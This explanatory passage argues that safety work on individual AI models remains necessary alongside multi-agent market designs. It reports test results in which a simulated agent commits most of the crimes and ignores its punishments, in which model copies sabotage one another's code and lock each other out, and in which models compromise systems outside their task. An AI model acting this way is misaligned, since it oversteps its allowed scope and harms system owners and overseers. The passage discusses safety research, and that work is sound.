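Work on markets should not replace work on individual models. The market proposal depends on safe individual agents, which is why Tomašev and colleagues make resistance to attack, reliable shutdown and alignment conditions of entry. In the simulated town, one agent committed nearly all the crimes and ignored its punishments, so changing that agent would have prevented more harm than better policing of the others.

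Better models can also resolve conflicts that no rule anticipated. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested began sabotaging one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, though its copies often locked the other copies out before making peace. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic concludes that neither intelligence nor alignment in individual agents is enough to produce good coordination.

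Measures applied to a single agent can also greatly reduce dangerous behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested how often models would compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the harness and instructions used in OpenAI's products. This result comes from one kind of test and doesn't show that a group would be equally restrained. But these protections still apply where nobody runs a market or enforces a shared rule, which for now includes most of the internet.
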